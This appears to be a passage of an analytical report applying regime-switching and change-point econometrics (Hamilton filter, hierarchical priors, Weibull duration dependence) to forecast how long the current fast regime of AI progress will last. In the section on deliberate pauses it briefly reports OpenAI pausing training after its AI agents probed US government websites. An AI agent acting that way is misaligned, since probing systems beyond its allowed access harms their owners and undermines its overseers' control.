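Kahn and Rich assumed that trend growth changes in occasional jumps. French (2001), in *Estimating changes in trend growth of total factor productivity*, tested this against the more usual assumption that trend growth drifts a little every quarter. Using TFP from 1959 to 1999, he found two very large shocks to trend growth in early 1973, each more than 2.5 standard deviations from zero. After allowing for a break in that year, he found no sign of any other change in trend growth. This favours a switching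 model over continuous drift, but the evidence comes from a single jump.

French then fitted two switching models. In one, recessions temporarily lower growth, and a switch occurs about every 25 years. This model dates the slowdown of the 1970s to 1984, because the deep recessions of the period account for the earlier weakness. The other model also allows for unusually fast growth just after recessions, which moves the date of the slowdown, the only clear switch in the sample, to 1974.

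Even in his preferred model, the one with fast recoveries, estimated trend growth rose only from 1.01% to 1.11% between 1995 and the end of 1999. *A Nonlinear Look at Trend MFP Growth and the Business Cycle* (French, 2005), which uses a model that treats output and hours separately, describes faster growth after 1995.

### Detection lags

These are the delays for each change of pace, with the dates that later analysis gives:

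| Change | Later dating | Model | First clear signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s slowdown | 1974 | French, preferred model | 1977 | About 3 years |
| 1990s speed-up | 1997 | Kahn and Rich | Early 1999 | Under 2 years |
| 1990s speed-up | 1996 | Foerster and Matthes | Around 2000 | About 4 years |
| 1990s speed-up | 1996 | French, preferred model | None by end of 1999 | At least 4 years |
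| 2000s slowdown | 2005 | Kahn and Rich | None by November 2006 | Over 1 year |

The real delays would often be longer, because several of these tests used parameters that analysts could only have estimated afterwards. In Foerster and Matthes's results, the high regime was almost half over before the model showed it clearly. Kahn and Rich cite the common view that such a delay contributed to double-digit inflation, because policymakers took years to notice the slowdown of the 1970s and kept interest rates too low.

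A rough calculation shows why the delay is about four years with TFP data alone. The gap between the regimes is 1.4 points and the noise is about 3.3, so an average quarter after a switch multiplies the odds of the new regime by only about 1.1. If the Hamilton filter gives the new regime a 10% probability when the switch happens, and every quarter after that provides average evidence, the probability reaches one half after about 16 quarters.

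A slowdown should be much quicker to detect in the ECI than in productivity if the two-state description in the earlier rough fit is right. The two states' growth rates differed by 3.9 points a quarter, with noise of about 1.2 points, so one quarter of growth at the old slow pace would raise the estimated probability of the slow state from 10% to more than 90%. If growth only halved, and the model included a state for that pace, the filter would need about two quarters. But the fit is fragile, and revisions to the index could reverse a signal, as revised pay data reversed one in 2006.

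### How the duration estimates compare with later spells

The three studies imply these average regime lengths, in quarters:

| Study | Data | Switches in the data | Mean fast regime | Mean slow regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, preferred model | TFP, 1959–1999 | 1 | 77 | 125 |
| Kahn and Rich | Output per hour and related series, 1947–2002 | 2 | 91 | 63 |
| Foerster and Matthes | TFP, 1947–2019 | 3 | 63 | 67 |

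Estimates of how long fast regimes last range from 16 to 23 years. Some of this spread comes from the different productivity measures, and some from the short fast regime that ended in 2004 or 2005, which only Foerster and Matthes could count as complete.

That regime lasted about 32 quarters by the Cleveland Fed's dates, roughly a third of Kahn and Rich's mean. Their exit probability implies that about 30% of fast regimes would be that short or shorter, so this doesn't refute their estimate. If the slow regime that followed is still going, it has lasted more than 80 quarters, longer than Foerster and Matthes's mean. Their model gives a slow regime about a 30% chance of lasting that long, so this doesn't refute their estimate either. Estimates this imprecise are hard to prove wrong, but a forecaster who relies on them can still be badly wrong. In early 1999, when the speed-up first became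 clear, Kahn and Rich's mean would have implied more than 22 further years of fast growth, but the regime lasted only about six more.

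## Borrowing a prior from other spells of fast progress

The data on AI barely constrain the exit probability, so a forecaster who wants a finite duration needs other evidence, most obviously the lengths of other regimes. Econometricians face the same problem with any series that has had only a few structural breaks. They assume that every regime's exit probability comes from one common distribution, and they estimate that distribution from the regimes that have ended.

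### Chib's change-point model

Much of this work builds on a model that the econometrician Siddhartha Chib set out in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (1998). As in any change-point model, the series passes through its M regimes in order. From one period to the next,

P(stay in regime m) = 1 − q_m

P(move to regime m + 1) = q_m

for every regime before the last, and q_M = 0. Each regime has its own exit probability and its own growth rate, so a new regime need not resemble an old one. The analyst fits the model with several values of M and compares the fits. Earlier methods searched every combination of break dates, which became impractical beyond a few breaks. Chib's method avoids the search by treating the regimes as a hidden Markov chain.

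The model can't forecast the next break on its own, because q_M = 0 rules one out. Letting q_M vary is not enough. No exit from the current regime has been observed, and if the exit probabilities are unrelated, the lengths of earlier regimes carry no information about q_M. The forecaster again has only the likelihood (1 − q)^n and a chosen prior.

Koop and Potter (2004), in *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models*, point out another difficulty. The model requires exactly M regimes to occur within the sample, so a series that hasn't reached the last regime by the second-last period must jump to it in the last one. Suppose a two-regime model covers 56 quarters and the exit probability is 0.05. The prior chance of a break in the final quarter is then 0.95^54, or 6%, compared with 0.3% without the requirement. The extra probability falls at the end of the sample, which matters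 most for forecasting.

### A common distribution for regime lengths

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2006, let the last regime end and link its exit probability to the others. Written with exits before stays, as in the beta distributions used so far, their model is

q_m ~ Beta(a, b), for every regime m, past or future

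θ_m ~ Normal(θ_0, V)

Here "~" means "is a random draw from", and θ_m stands for the coefficients that describe the series in regime m, such as its average growth. The numbers a, b, θ_0 and V are also unknown and have priors of their own. Statisticians call this two-layer structure a hierarchical prior.

A finished regime of L periods contains L − 1 stays and one exit, so its exit probability has the posterior Beta(a + 1, b + L − 1). The finished regimes together determine which values of a and b are plausible, and these values inform the exit probabilities of the current and later regimes. A forecast averages over the possible futures (no break, a break next period, and so on), with new coefficients drawn from the common distribution after each break.

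Pesaran and colleagues tested this on the monthly interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1947. With data to December 1997, the best-supported model had six breaks, and its seven regimes lasted 37 to 156 months. They then forecast the next 60 months, with a root mean squared error of 1.37 percentage points when the model allowed new breaks and 1.58 when it didn't. Three simpler methods, which used the full sample, used a five-year window or gave older data less weight, had errors of 2.0 to 2.1 points.

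These results are weaker evidence than they look. All 60 forecasts start from the same month, and the rate fell sharply after 2000, so a single break probably explains most of the advantage. The working paper also adds one exit to the current regime's count, although that regime hadn't ended. By a rough calculation from the paper's average estimates, this raises the chance of a break within the 60 months from 27% to 51%. The extra exit helped here because a break did come, but it would make any forecast for AI too short.

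Koop and Potter wanted a model in which the most likely regime length need not be one period, as it is under the geometric distribution. They used

L_m − 1 ~ Poisson(λ_m)

λ_m ~ Gamma(α, β)

where L_m is the length of regime m and β is estimated from all the regimes. Lengths then cluster around λ_m + 1, which makes the exit probability depend on the regime's age. The number of regimes is unknown, and some of them may begin after the sample ends. After a break, the new coefficients are centred on those of the last regime, whereas Pesaran and colleagues centre them on the average of all regimes. Koop and Potter's version seems closer to AI, since nobody expects progress after 2026 to revert to an average that includes the 1980s.

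They fitted the model to US GDP growth from 1947 to 2004, letting only the volatility change, and found about 40 regimes, or one every six quarters. Their results were closer to those of a model that allows a change every quarter than to those of a model that allows one break. They did not score the forecasts against later data.

Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) later made that comparison in *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series*, running versions of both models, and several simpler ones, on 23 quarterly US series. Models that allow breaks or steadily changing coefficients had the smallest error in 83% of the series one quarter ahead and in 70% four quarters ahead. But most of the gains were under 5%, and no single model was consistently best. For the Treasury bill rate, the best model with breaks beat the best one without them by 6% one quarter ahead but lost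 by 11% four quarters ahead. Bauwens and colleagues gave Koop and Potter's model geometric lengths to keep the computation manageable, so their results don't show whether Poisson lengths help.

The case for a hierarchical prior in AI therefore depends more on need than on a record of accurate forecasts. Bauwens and colleagues explain that a forecaster can't put a probability on a future break unless the prior describes how breaks arise.

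### Where comparable spells might come from

The Treasury bill series contains six finished regimes. AI has had none since 2012 unless the 2024 acceleration counts as an exit, and the present boom may not end the way the two earlier ones did, so the forecaster has to use spells of fast progress outside AI. Borrowing from them is fair if the forecaster, before seeing how long any of them lasted, had no reason to expect AI's spell to be longer or shorter, but no candidate fully meets this condition.

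**National growth spurts.** Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, argue that abnormally rapid economic growth rarely persists, although forecasters invariably extrapolate it. An earlier version, *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean*, reports that medium-term growth often shifts by four percentage points a year or more outside the rich countries, and that spells of super-rapid growth are usually short. Pritchett and Summers call China's 35-year record remarkable and say their analysis doesn't imply that a sharp slowdown there is inevitable.

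Countries' growth spurts are an attractive source for the prior because many countries have comparable data and fairly abrupt changes of pace. But poor countries can grow quickly by adopting methods that richer ones already use, and they have less left to adopt as they catch up. The leading AI developers have nobody ahead of them to copy, so this one common reason for growth spurts to end doesn't apply to them. Other reasons, such as investing more than the returns justify, might.

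Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik's *Growth Accelerations* (2005) offers a larger sample of more than 80 episodes since the 1950s. It counts an acceleration only if the faster growth lasted at least eight years. An average length from this sample would be too high because the shorter spells are missing. If the exit probability is constant, the forecaster can correct for this by counting only each episode's years after the eighth.

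**Successive methods in machine learning.** In 2019 Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* analysed the abstracts of 16,625 AI papers from a large online archive. She found a shift towards machine learning around 2000 and a rise in neural networks from the early 2010s. She also reported computer scientist Pedro Domingos's view that a different technique has dominated each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and then neural networks again.

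This source is the closest to AI in subject, and it gives five finished spells of about ten years each. The lengths are so even because the spells are dated by decade, though, and a technique can dominate a field without making it progress quickly. Domingos expected another change in the 2020s, which hasn't happened yet.

**Improvement trends in single technologies.** These trends look the most like the AI series because they are often straight lines on a log scale. The best known is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which held for roughly half a century. Training compute followed its older trend for 58 years, from 1952 to 2010. This source also has the strongest selection bias, because a list of well-known trends leaves out most of the technologies that improved quickly for five years and then stalled. The old compute trend was AI's slow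 regime, and a fast one may not last as long.

### From a set of lengths to a posterior

Turning any of these into a forecast takes four steps:

1. Add up the years in all the spells, including unfinished ones, and divide by the number of exits. Call the result D, the average length.
2. Choose w, the number of exits that the borrowed evidence should be worth.
3. Set the prior to Beta(w, w(D − 1)), which has a mean exit probability of 1/D.
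4. Add AI's own record. After n years without an exit, the posterior is Beta(w, w(D − 1) + n).

Unfinished spells affect the estimate in step 1, as they did for the AI booms. Suppose that four growth spurts ended after an average of seven years. China's spurt, which had not ended when Pritchett and Summers wrote, adds 35 years but no exit, so D rises from 7 to almost 16.

For the machine-learning methods, D is 10. With w = 2 the prior is Beta(2, 18), and 14 years without an exit turn it into Beta(2, 32). The posterior mean of 1/q is (2 + 32 − 1)/(2 − 1), or 33 years. This is far above the ten years that went in because, as with the uniform prior, a small chance of a tiny q pulls the mean up. The prior's mean duration is already 19 years, and with w = 2 each further year without an exit adds one more. The chance that the regime continues is

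P(at least h more years) = (32 × 33)/((32 + h)(33 + h))

which gives 58% for ten more years and a median of about 13.

The next table repeats the calculation with other sources and the same w. The seven years for growth spurts is illustrative, and the 18 years for productivity is the average length of a fast regime by Fernald's dates.

| Source of lengths | D, years | Prior | Mean duration, years | Median years left | Ten more years | Ten more years, regime from 2024 |
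|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth spurts (illustrative) | 7 | Beta(2, 12) | 27 | 11 | 53% | 35% |
| Machine-learning methods | 10 | Beta(2, 18) | 33 | 13 | 58% | 45% |
| Fast US productivity regimes | 18 | Beta(2, 34) | 49 | 20 | 69% | 62% |
| Training compute before 2010 | 58 | Beta(2, 114) | 129 | 53 | 86% | 85% |

The median for the deep-learning era ranges from 11 to 53 years. Without the compute row it ranges from 11 to 20, which is narrower than the range between the uniform and Jeffreys priors. The compute row is also the most doubtful, because it counts a single spell as two exits. For the regime that began in 2024, the estimate is close to the prior's.

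### How much the borrowed spells should count

The choice of w can matter as much as the choice of source. These figures keep D at 10 years and AI's 14 years without an exit, and change only w:

| Exits the prior is worth (w) | Mean duration, years | Median years left | Ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 23 | 70% |
| 2 | 33 | 13 | 58% |
| 5 | 16 | 9 | 47% |
| 80 | 10 | 7 | 36% |

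The last row shows the estimate a forecaster would get from 80 growth spurts averaging ten years if each counted in full. AI's own 14 years then hardly affect the result. Its apparent precision depends on AI having the same exit probability as the average of 80 national economies. More spells give a better estimate of that average, but they don't make AI any more like it.

In the hierarchical model, w determines how much exit probabilities vary between regimes. When q is small, their standard deviation is about 1/√w times their mean, so setting w to 80 assumes a standard deviation of only about 11% of the mean, and setting it to 2 assumes about 70%. The forecaster therefore has to judge how much the exit probabilities of unrelated fast regimes differ, and 11% is hard to defend for a group that includes both South Korea's economy and the transistor.

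As a rough benchmark, Pesaran and colleagues' average estimate of a, which corresponds to w, was 0.83. So six finished regimes in the same interest-rate series counted for less than one exit as evidence about a new regime, and spells from another field should hardly count for more. But this benchmark is uncertain. The six lengths vary less than a constant exit probability would tend to produce, which points to a higher a, so the low estimate probably partly reflects their priors on a and b. Their b of 28.54 makes the average exit probability about 1 in 35 per month, although the finished regimes lasted 84 months on average.

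Much longer records don't remove the problem. Koop and Potter (2006), in *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks*, refitted their model to 59 years of quarterly GDP data under nine versions of the prior on regime lengths. The estimated number of regimes ranged from 12 to 78, so the average regime length ranged from 19 quarters down to three. If the prior can change the estimate sixfold with that much data, a single duration published for AI under one prior mostly reflects that prior.

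### Reporting several priors

The simplest remedy is to show the whole table and say which rows seem most relevant. A forecaster who needs one number can instead average the sources, giving each a starting weight and then updating the weights by how well each prior predicted AI's 14 years without an exit. The four priors in the table on sources gave that outcome probabilities of 22%, 32%, 51% and 79%, in order of D. With equal starting weights, the posterior weights are 12%, 18%, 27% and 43%.

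The averaged forecast is a 72% chance of ten more years and a median of 26 years. Removing the compute trend and starting again with equal weights on the other three rows lowers these to 62% and 16 years. Including one row, based on one spell, therefore raises the median by ten years. Updating increased that row's influence, because a prior that expects very long spells always predicts an unbroken record best. The record justifies raising the row's weight by a factor of 3.6 relative to the growth spurts, but that can't make up for a poor reason to include the row in the first place.

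The starting weights should therefore reflect how well each source resembles AI, and the forecaster should fix them before seeing the forecasts. A forecaster might defensibly give the compute trend a tenth of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other sources. With these weights and the same updating, the chance of ten more years is 67% and the median is 19 years. The forecaster should publish the weights along with w and D for each source, so that a reader who thinks AI is more like a growth spurt than like Moore's law can redo the calculation.

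## When the chance of an end changes with age, inputs or policy

The forecasts so far have assumed that the fast regime has the same exit probability, q, every year. A borrowed prior changes the estimate of q but keeps that assumption. The true q could depend on how long the regime has lasted, or on conditions such as spending, electricity supply and government policy. Economists have modeled both possibilities for the business cycle.

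### Exit probabilities that depend on age

Duration dependence is positive if old spells are more likely to end than young ones, and negative if they are less likely. *Duration-Dependent Transitions in a Markov Model of U.S. GNP Growth* (Durland and McCurdy, 1994) added duration dependence to Hamilton's model. Its version of the filter estimates both which state the economy is in and how long it has been there. The paper found duration dependence in postwar US recessions but not in expansions.

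Lam (1997), in *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence*, let average growth change with age too. In his model, the probability that an expansion of age d quarters continues is

p(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b_0 + b_1(d − 1))))

where b_1 is the effect of each extra quarter, up to a maximum age of 40 quarters. This logistic function keeps the probability between 0 and 1, and b_1 = 0 gives the constant p of the standard model.

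With data from 1952 to 1996, Lam found a positive b_1, so expansions are more likely to end when they are young. The probability that an expansion continues for another quarter is barely 0.80 at the start, 0.90 after 10 quarters and 0.95 after 20. These figures imply a b_1 of about 0.08. By a rough calculation with that value, the chance of lasting 10 more quarters is 19% for a new expansion, 46% for one that is 10 quarters old and 70% for one that is 20 quarters old. With a constant p, all three chances would be equal.

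This result depends on the model's other assumptions. When Lam kept average growth constant within each phase, he found no significant duration dependence in expansions or recessions, so Durland and McCurdy's finding for recessions didn't hold in longer, revised data. The effect in expansions became significant only when growth could also slow with age. When he let growth vary with age but kept the transition probabilities constant, growth fell from about 1.6% a quarter at the start of an expansion to 0.5% after eight years. His most flexible version, in which both change with age, shows the same pattern. A fast regime in AI could likewise become less likely to end while its progress slows.

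Lam's pattern could also arise from a mixture of expansions whose individual exit probabilities stay constant. Suppose half of all expansions have a quarterly exit probability of 20% and half have 5%. The average is 12.5% for new expansions but 7.3% for those that survive ten quarters, because most of the expansions with the 20% probability have ended by then. The Lindy effect can arise in the same way.

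Berge and Pfajfar (2019), in *Duration dependence, monetary policy asymmetries, and the business cycle*, reached the opposite conclusion about expansions. They used monthly unemployment rates from 1976 to 2015 to date the business cycles of the 50 US states and Washington, DC, and found 247 completed expansions. A state whose expansion has lasted 42 months, the median, has a 3.3% monthly chance of entering a recession. At 170 months, about the longest expansion in the sample, the chance is 4.5%.

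If these probabilities stayed constant from then on, the expected time left would be 30 months for the median expansion and 22 months for the old one. The difference is modest, and interest-rate spreads had a stronger effect than age. The 247 expansions also provide less evidence than 247 independent expansions would, because national recessions ended many of them at about the same time.

At the national level, Berge and Pfajfar had only 11 expansions. They used the Weibull form, in which the exit rate at age t is

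h(t) = αλt^(α−1)

The exit rate rises with age if the shape α is above 1, stays constant if α is 1 and falls if α is below 1, while λ sets its overall level. The national estimate of α was 1.54 with a standard error of 0.42, so two standard errors either side gives a range of 0.7 to 2.4. Eleven expansions are therefore too few to show whether the exit rate rises or falls with age, and AI has had at most three booms.

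### What one unfinished spell says about the shape

Under the Weibull form, the chance that a regime lasts more than t years is exp(−λt^α). Suppose that the median length of a fast regime is 25 years and that AI's regime has already lasted 14. These are the forecasts for three shapes:

| Shape α | Exit rate with age | Chance of reaching 14 years | Chance of an exit next year | Ten more years | Thirty more years |
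|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises | 80% | 3.2% | 66% | 15% |
| 1 | Constant | 68% | 2.7% | 76% | 44% |
| ½ | Falls | 60% | 1.8% | 85% | 67% |

The shape parameter affects the thirty-year forecast much more than the ten-year one. But the record of 14 years without an exit is only 1.4 times as likely under a shape of 2 as under a shape of ½, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them.

Even this small difference comes from the assumed median. An unfinished spell contributes one number to the likelihood, the chance of surviving to its present age, and the analyst can adjust λ to make that chance the same for any shape. If λ is set so that the median is 14 years for each shape, all three fit the record equally well. The chance of ten more years is then 26% for a shape of 2, 61% for a constant exit rate and 81% for a shape of ½. More years without an exit would not show which shape is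 right, because the analyst could adjust λ again.

Finished spells give some information about the shape. Fitting a Weibull distribution to the three AI booms, two that lasted 18 and 7 years and one still running after 14, gives a best estimate for α of about 2.8. The usual likelihood method gives a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 7.6, which is too narrow because there are only two exits. The data are less than three times as likely under a shape of 3 as under a constant exit rate, but the two imply very different forecasts. With the best-fitting λ for each, the chance that the current boom lasts ten more years is 8% for a shape of 3 and 60% for a constant exit rate. The two finished lengths also depend on the disputed dates of the AI winters, so this is weak evidence for a rising exit rate.

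### Exit probabilities driven by outside variables

Age is a poor stand-in for the causes of an exit, so the analyst may prefer to model the causes directly. Li and Liu (2021), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Regime-Switching Models*, describe the approach that Diebold, Lee and Weinbach introduced in 1994, in which the transition probability is a function of variables already known when the period begins. With one such variable z, the usual logistic form gives

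q_t = 1/(1 + exp(c_0 + c_1 z_{t−1}))

where c_1 measures how strongly z affects the exit probability. If c_1 is negative, a higher z makes an exit more likely. If c_1 is zero, q is constant.

Suppose q is 5% this year, c_1 is −1 and z rises by one unit a year. Each unit multiplies the odds of an exit by 2.7, so q becomes 13% next year, then 28%, then 51%. The chance that the regime lasts all four years is 29%, compared with 81% if q had stayed at 5%. The expected duration is no longer 1/q, because it depends on the whole future path of z. A forecaster who uses electricity prices as the driver therefore also has to forecast electricity prices.

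Filardo (1994), in *Business-Cycle Phases and Their Transitional Dynamics*, applied the method to monthly US output. The phases he inferred closely matched the traditional business-cycle dates, and many of the economic variables he tried helped to predict turning points. According to Estima, the published results contain clear errors and cannot be reproduced from the data he supplied.

Filardo (1998), in *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities*, later explained that the standard estimation method is valid only if z carries no information about the current regime beyond what observed growth provides. Otherwise the analyst generally has to model z and growth together. Using last period's z usually avoids the problem, but not if growth responds to the regime with a delay.

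Spending on AI could easily fail this condition. Investors and developers see unreleased models and research results, and they spend more when they expect progress to continue. Last year's spending may therefore indicate the regime before benchmark scores do, and a model that treats spending only as a cause could overestimate its effect.

### Why these effects are hard to estimate

Modée, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities*, tested how well the coefficients that drive the transition probabilities can be recovered from simulated data. In their simplest case with an outside variable, the true coefficients were 0.20 and −0.20, and the typical error was 0.31 with 500 observations and 0.19 with 1,000. The errors were this large even though the regimes switched often, with about 33 exits from each regime in 500 observations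 at the baseline staying probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90.

With three regimes the problems were worse. When each period's growth drove the next period's transition probabilities, 4 of 44 fits gave coefficients above 10 in absolute value, although the true values were about 0.05 at most. In series of 500 observations, nominal 95% intervals for the transition probabilities contained the true value only 67.5% of the time. Average growth in each regime was much easier to estimate. In an application to 63 years of monthly US Treasury yields, the level of yields helped to explain the switches, but no AI series is nearly that long.

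A model's forecasts for the next period are also a weak test of its exit probabilities. Modée and colleagues fitted models with constant and changing probabilities to the same simulated series, and the models' errors one period ahead differed by less than 1%. Each forecast depended mostly on the average growth of the regimes. A model could therefore predict next quarter's gain in AI capabilities well and still be badly wrong about how long the fast regime will last.

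Erlandsson (2004), in *Reconnecting the Markov Switching Model with Economic Fundamentals*, shows that maximum likelihood is also biased towards variables that jump just before a switch and against causes that raise the risk slowly. In his example, a country's debt builds up until lenders refuse to lend more. The debt is the underlying cause, but a cut in the country's credit rating just before the crisis fits the data better.

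Suppose a regime ends after ten periods. If a slow cause gives a 10% exit probability in every period, the probability of this outcome is 0.9^9 × 0.1, or 3.9%. If a signal gives no chance of an exit for nine periods and a 90% chance in the tenth, the probability is 90%, about 23 times as high. When Erlandsson's model includes both variables, the signal's coefficient grows without limit and the slow cause appears to have no effect, even if it generated the data.

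His remedy adds a penalty to the likelihood when the exit probability changes abruptly. For US GDP, this improved forecasts of recessions more than four quarters ahead. But the researcher chooses the size of the penalty, and so must judge how gradually risks build up.

If fast progress in AI ended soon after a funding crisis or a government order, this bias would be at its most extreme, because the data would contain one exit and a variable that predicted it perfectly. An analyst could learn little from the fitted model about whether power shortages or falling returns had made the exit likely years earlier.

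### Limits on training time, money and power

The evidence on causes therefore has to come mostly from outside the switching model. The limit on training time is the cause whose timing is easiest to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile training run is about nine months, because developers who wait can use better algorithms and hardware. It estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing for the same money each year. Together, these improvements make a month of training about 4.05 times as productive a year later.

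A developer with a fixed finishing date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better tools. The useful output of a run lasting T years is proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), which is highest at T = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.715 years. That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best run length, to 5.7 months if algorithms improved sixfold a year.

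Spending matters more for the growth of compute. Excluding the effect of longer runs, training compute grows about 2.9-fold a year. Better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.35, and the remaining factor of about 2.1 comes mainly from buying or using more chips. If run length and spending on chips both stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.35-fold a year and double every 28 months. That is slower than before 2010, when compute doubled every 18 months, so a two-state model of compute would classify it as an exit from the fast regime.

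Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon can't keep increasing their capital spending at the present rate for long. Their combined total is set to reach $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). This includes all capital spending, not only AI. At the same growth rate, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of current US GDP. Unless revenue grows at a similar pace, investors will probably slow the increase well before then, so the exit probability for fast compute growth should rise over the next few years.

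Electricity is a similar constraint. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest one in operation at about 946 megawatts. If that site doubled its power every year, it would need about 15 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. Developers can ease this constraint by using more efficient chips or spreading a training run across several sites.

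These limits apply to compute, but capabilities also depend on algorithms. Compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so the effective compute behind the best models grows 12-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 1.35 times a year, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year, but its logarithmic growth rate would fall by 44%. This could look like a slower regime or a bad year, depending on the gap between the model's two states. The calculation assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same speed, although researchers need compute to test new ideas.

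### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also slow progress on purpose, as OpenAI did in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks and had delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported a wider pause after OpenAI's AI agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

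Pauses of a few weeks would barely show up in quarterly data. One developer's pause also has less effect when a rival is close behind, because series such as the ECI track the best model from any company. A coordinated pause would have a much larger effect, but a US-imposed pause is less likely in the near term because President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

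The reasons for these pauses still suggest a rising exit probability. OpenAI stopped because its models had become capable enough to cause harm, and more capable models will probably give developers and governments more reasons to stop. Because fast progress is a cause of the exit, the pauses would probably also fail Filardo's condition for a valid driver.

Monetary policy offers a loose comparison. Berge and Pfajfar found that unexpected tightening raised the chance that an expansion would end by more than unexpected loosening lowered it. There is no evidence that AI policy works the same way, but if it did, a restriction would change the exit probability more than a subsidy of similar size.

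An analyst who wants to treat a pause as an exit needs to set a minimum size or length for it. Berge and Pfajfar counted only recessions in which unemployment rose by at least half a percentage point, because smaller movements could be survey errors. A similar rule for AI might require two or more quarters of slow growth. The analyst should choose the rule before the next pause begins.

### AI that speeds up AI research

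The main argument for a longer fast regime is that AI can do some of the work of improving AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems could do all of this work while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Better software would provide more and better AI researchers, who would improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

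Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long, and progress accelerates. If r is ½, each takes twice as long, and progress fades. If r is 1, the pace is constant. Eth and Davidson conclude from past rates of software progress and growth in the number of researchers that r is probably above 1.

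They discuss two obstacles. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models takes months. They think developers might get around both, because better algorithms have repeatedly cut the computing power that a given task needs. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system at a given accuracy fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. But software improved while computing power was growing rapidly, so its past progress may overstate what researchers could achieve without more chips.

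Current systems do only part of this work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

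If AI research assistance only offsets the growing difficulty of research, the exit probability of the fast regime falls and the regime lasts longer. If it more than offsets that difficulty, progress moves into an even faster regime, which also ends the present one. A single exit probability can't distinguish an end caused by a power shortage from one caused by an acceleration, so a forecaster has to estimate a separate probability for each.

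### What expert judgement has to supply

A forecaster can combine a dated limit with a constant exit probability, but the calculation needs a number that no AI series can provide. Take Epoch's estimate that training runs will reach their longest worthwhile length around May 2027. Suppose that developers haven't reached the limit yet, that the regime has a 5% yearly chance of ending for other reasons, and that reaching the limit ends it with probability w. Fitting a bell curve to Epoch's median and 90% interval, with a different width on each side, gives these figures for the next four years:

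| Year from October 2026 | Chance that the limit arrives in that year | Exit probability if w = 0.1 | Exit probability if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 9% | 27% |
| 2 | 32% | 8% | 25% |
| 3 | 16% | 7% | 18% |
| 4 | 5% | 6% | 10% |

The chance that the regime lasts all four years is 73% if w is 0.1 and 41% if w is 0.5. The lower value is easier to defend, because an end to longer runs would by itself slow the growth of compute only modestly. In both columns the exit probability starts high and falls as the limit passes. A dated limit therefore need not make the exit probability rise steadily with age, as a Weibull shape above 1 would. Limits on spending and power have no such date, so an expert would have to estimate their timing as well as w.

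A forecaster who relies on age alone also has to choose the shape by judgement. One option is to give shapes of 2, 1 and ½ equal weight, with the median of 25 years used earlier, and update the weights for 14 years without an exit. The averaged chance that the regime lasts is then 75% for ten more years and 39% for thirty. The constant exit rate gives 76% and 44%, so if the median is right, it is a reasonable approximation for ten years but less so for thirty. Over ten years, doubts about the median matter more than doubts about the shape. With a median of 14 years, the constant-rate forecast falls from 76% to 61%.

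## Turning a duration estimate into a forecast of AI progress

A survival probability is the chance that the fast regime will last until a given date, but forecasters usually want to know what AI will be able to do by then. To estimate that, they also need a pace of progress for each regime and a way to combine the possible futures.

### From the present regime to a future one

The calculation has three steps:

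1. Estimate f, the chance that the series is in the fast regime now. The Hamilton filter supplies this.
2. Work out the chance of each regime h periods ahead.
3. Repeat step 2 for many values of the exit probability q, and average the results using the posterior probability of each value as its weight.

Step 2 uses the transition matrix, a table of the chances of every move in one period. As before, r is the chance that the slow regime ends:

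| Regime now | Fast next period | Slow next period |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 − q | q |
| Slow | r | 1 − r |

Multiplying this matrix by itself h times gives the chances for h periods ahead, a result that Hamilton states for any number of regimes. With two regimes it reduces to

chance of the fast regime after h periods = F + (1 − q − r)^h × (f − F)

where F = r/(q + r) is the share of time that the series spends in the fast regime over the long run. The forecast for growth in that period is the average of the two regimes' growth rates, weighted by these chances. Adding up the periods gives the total change.

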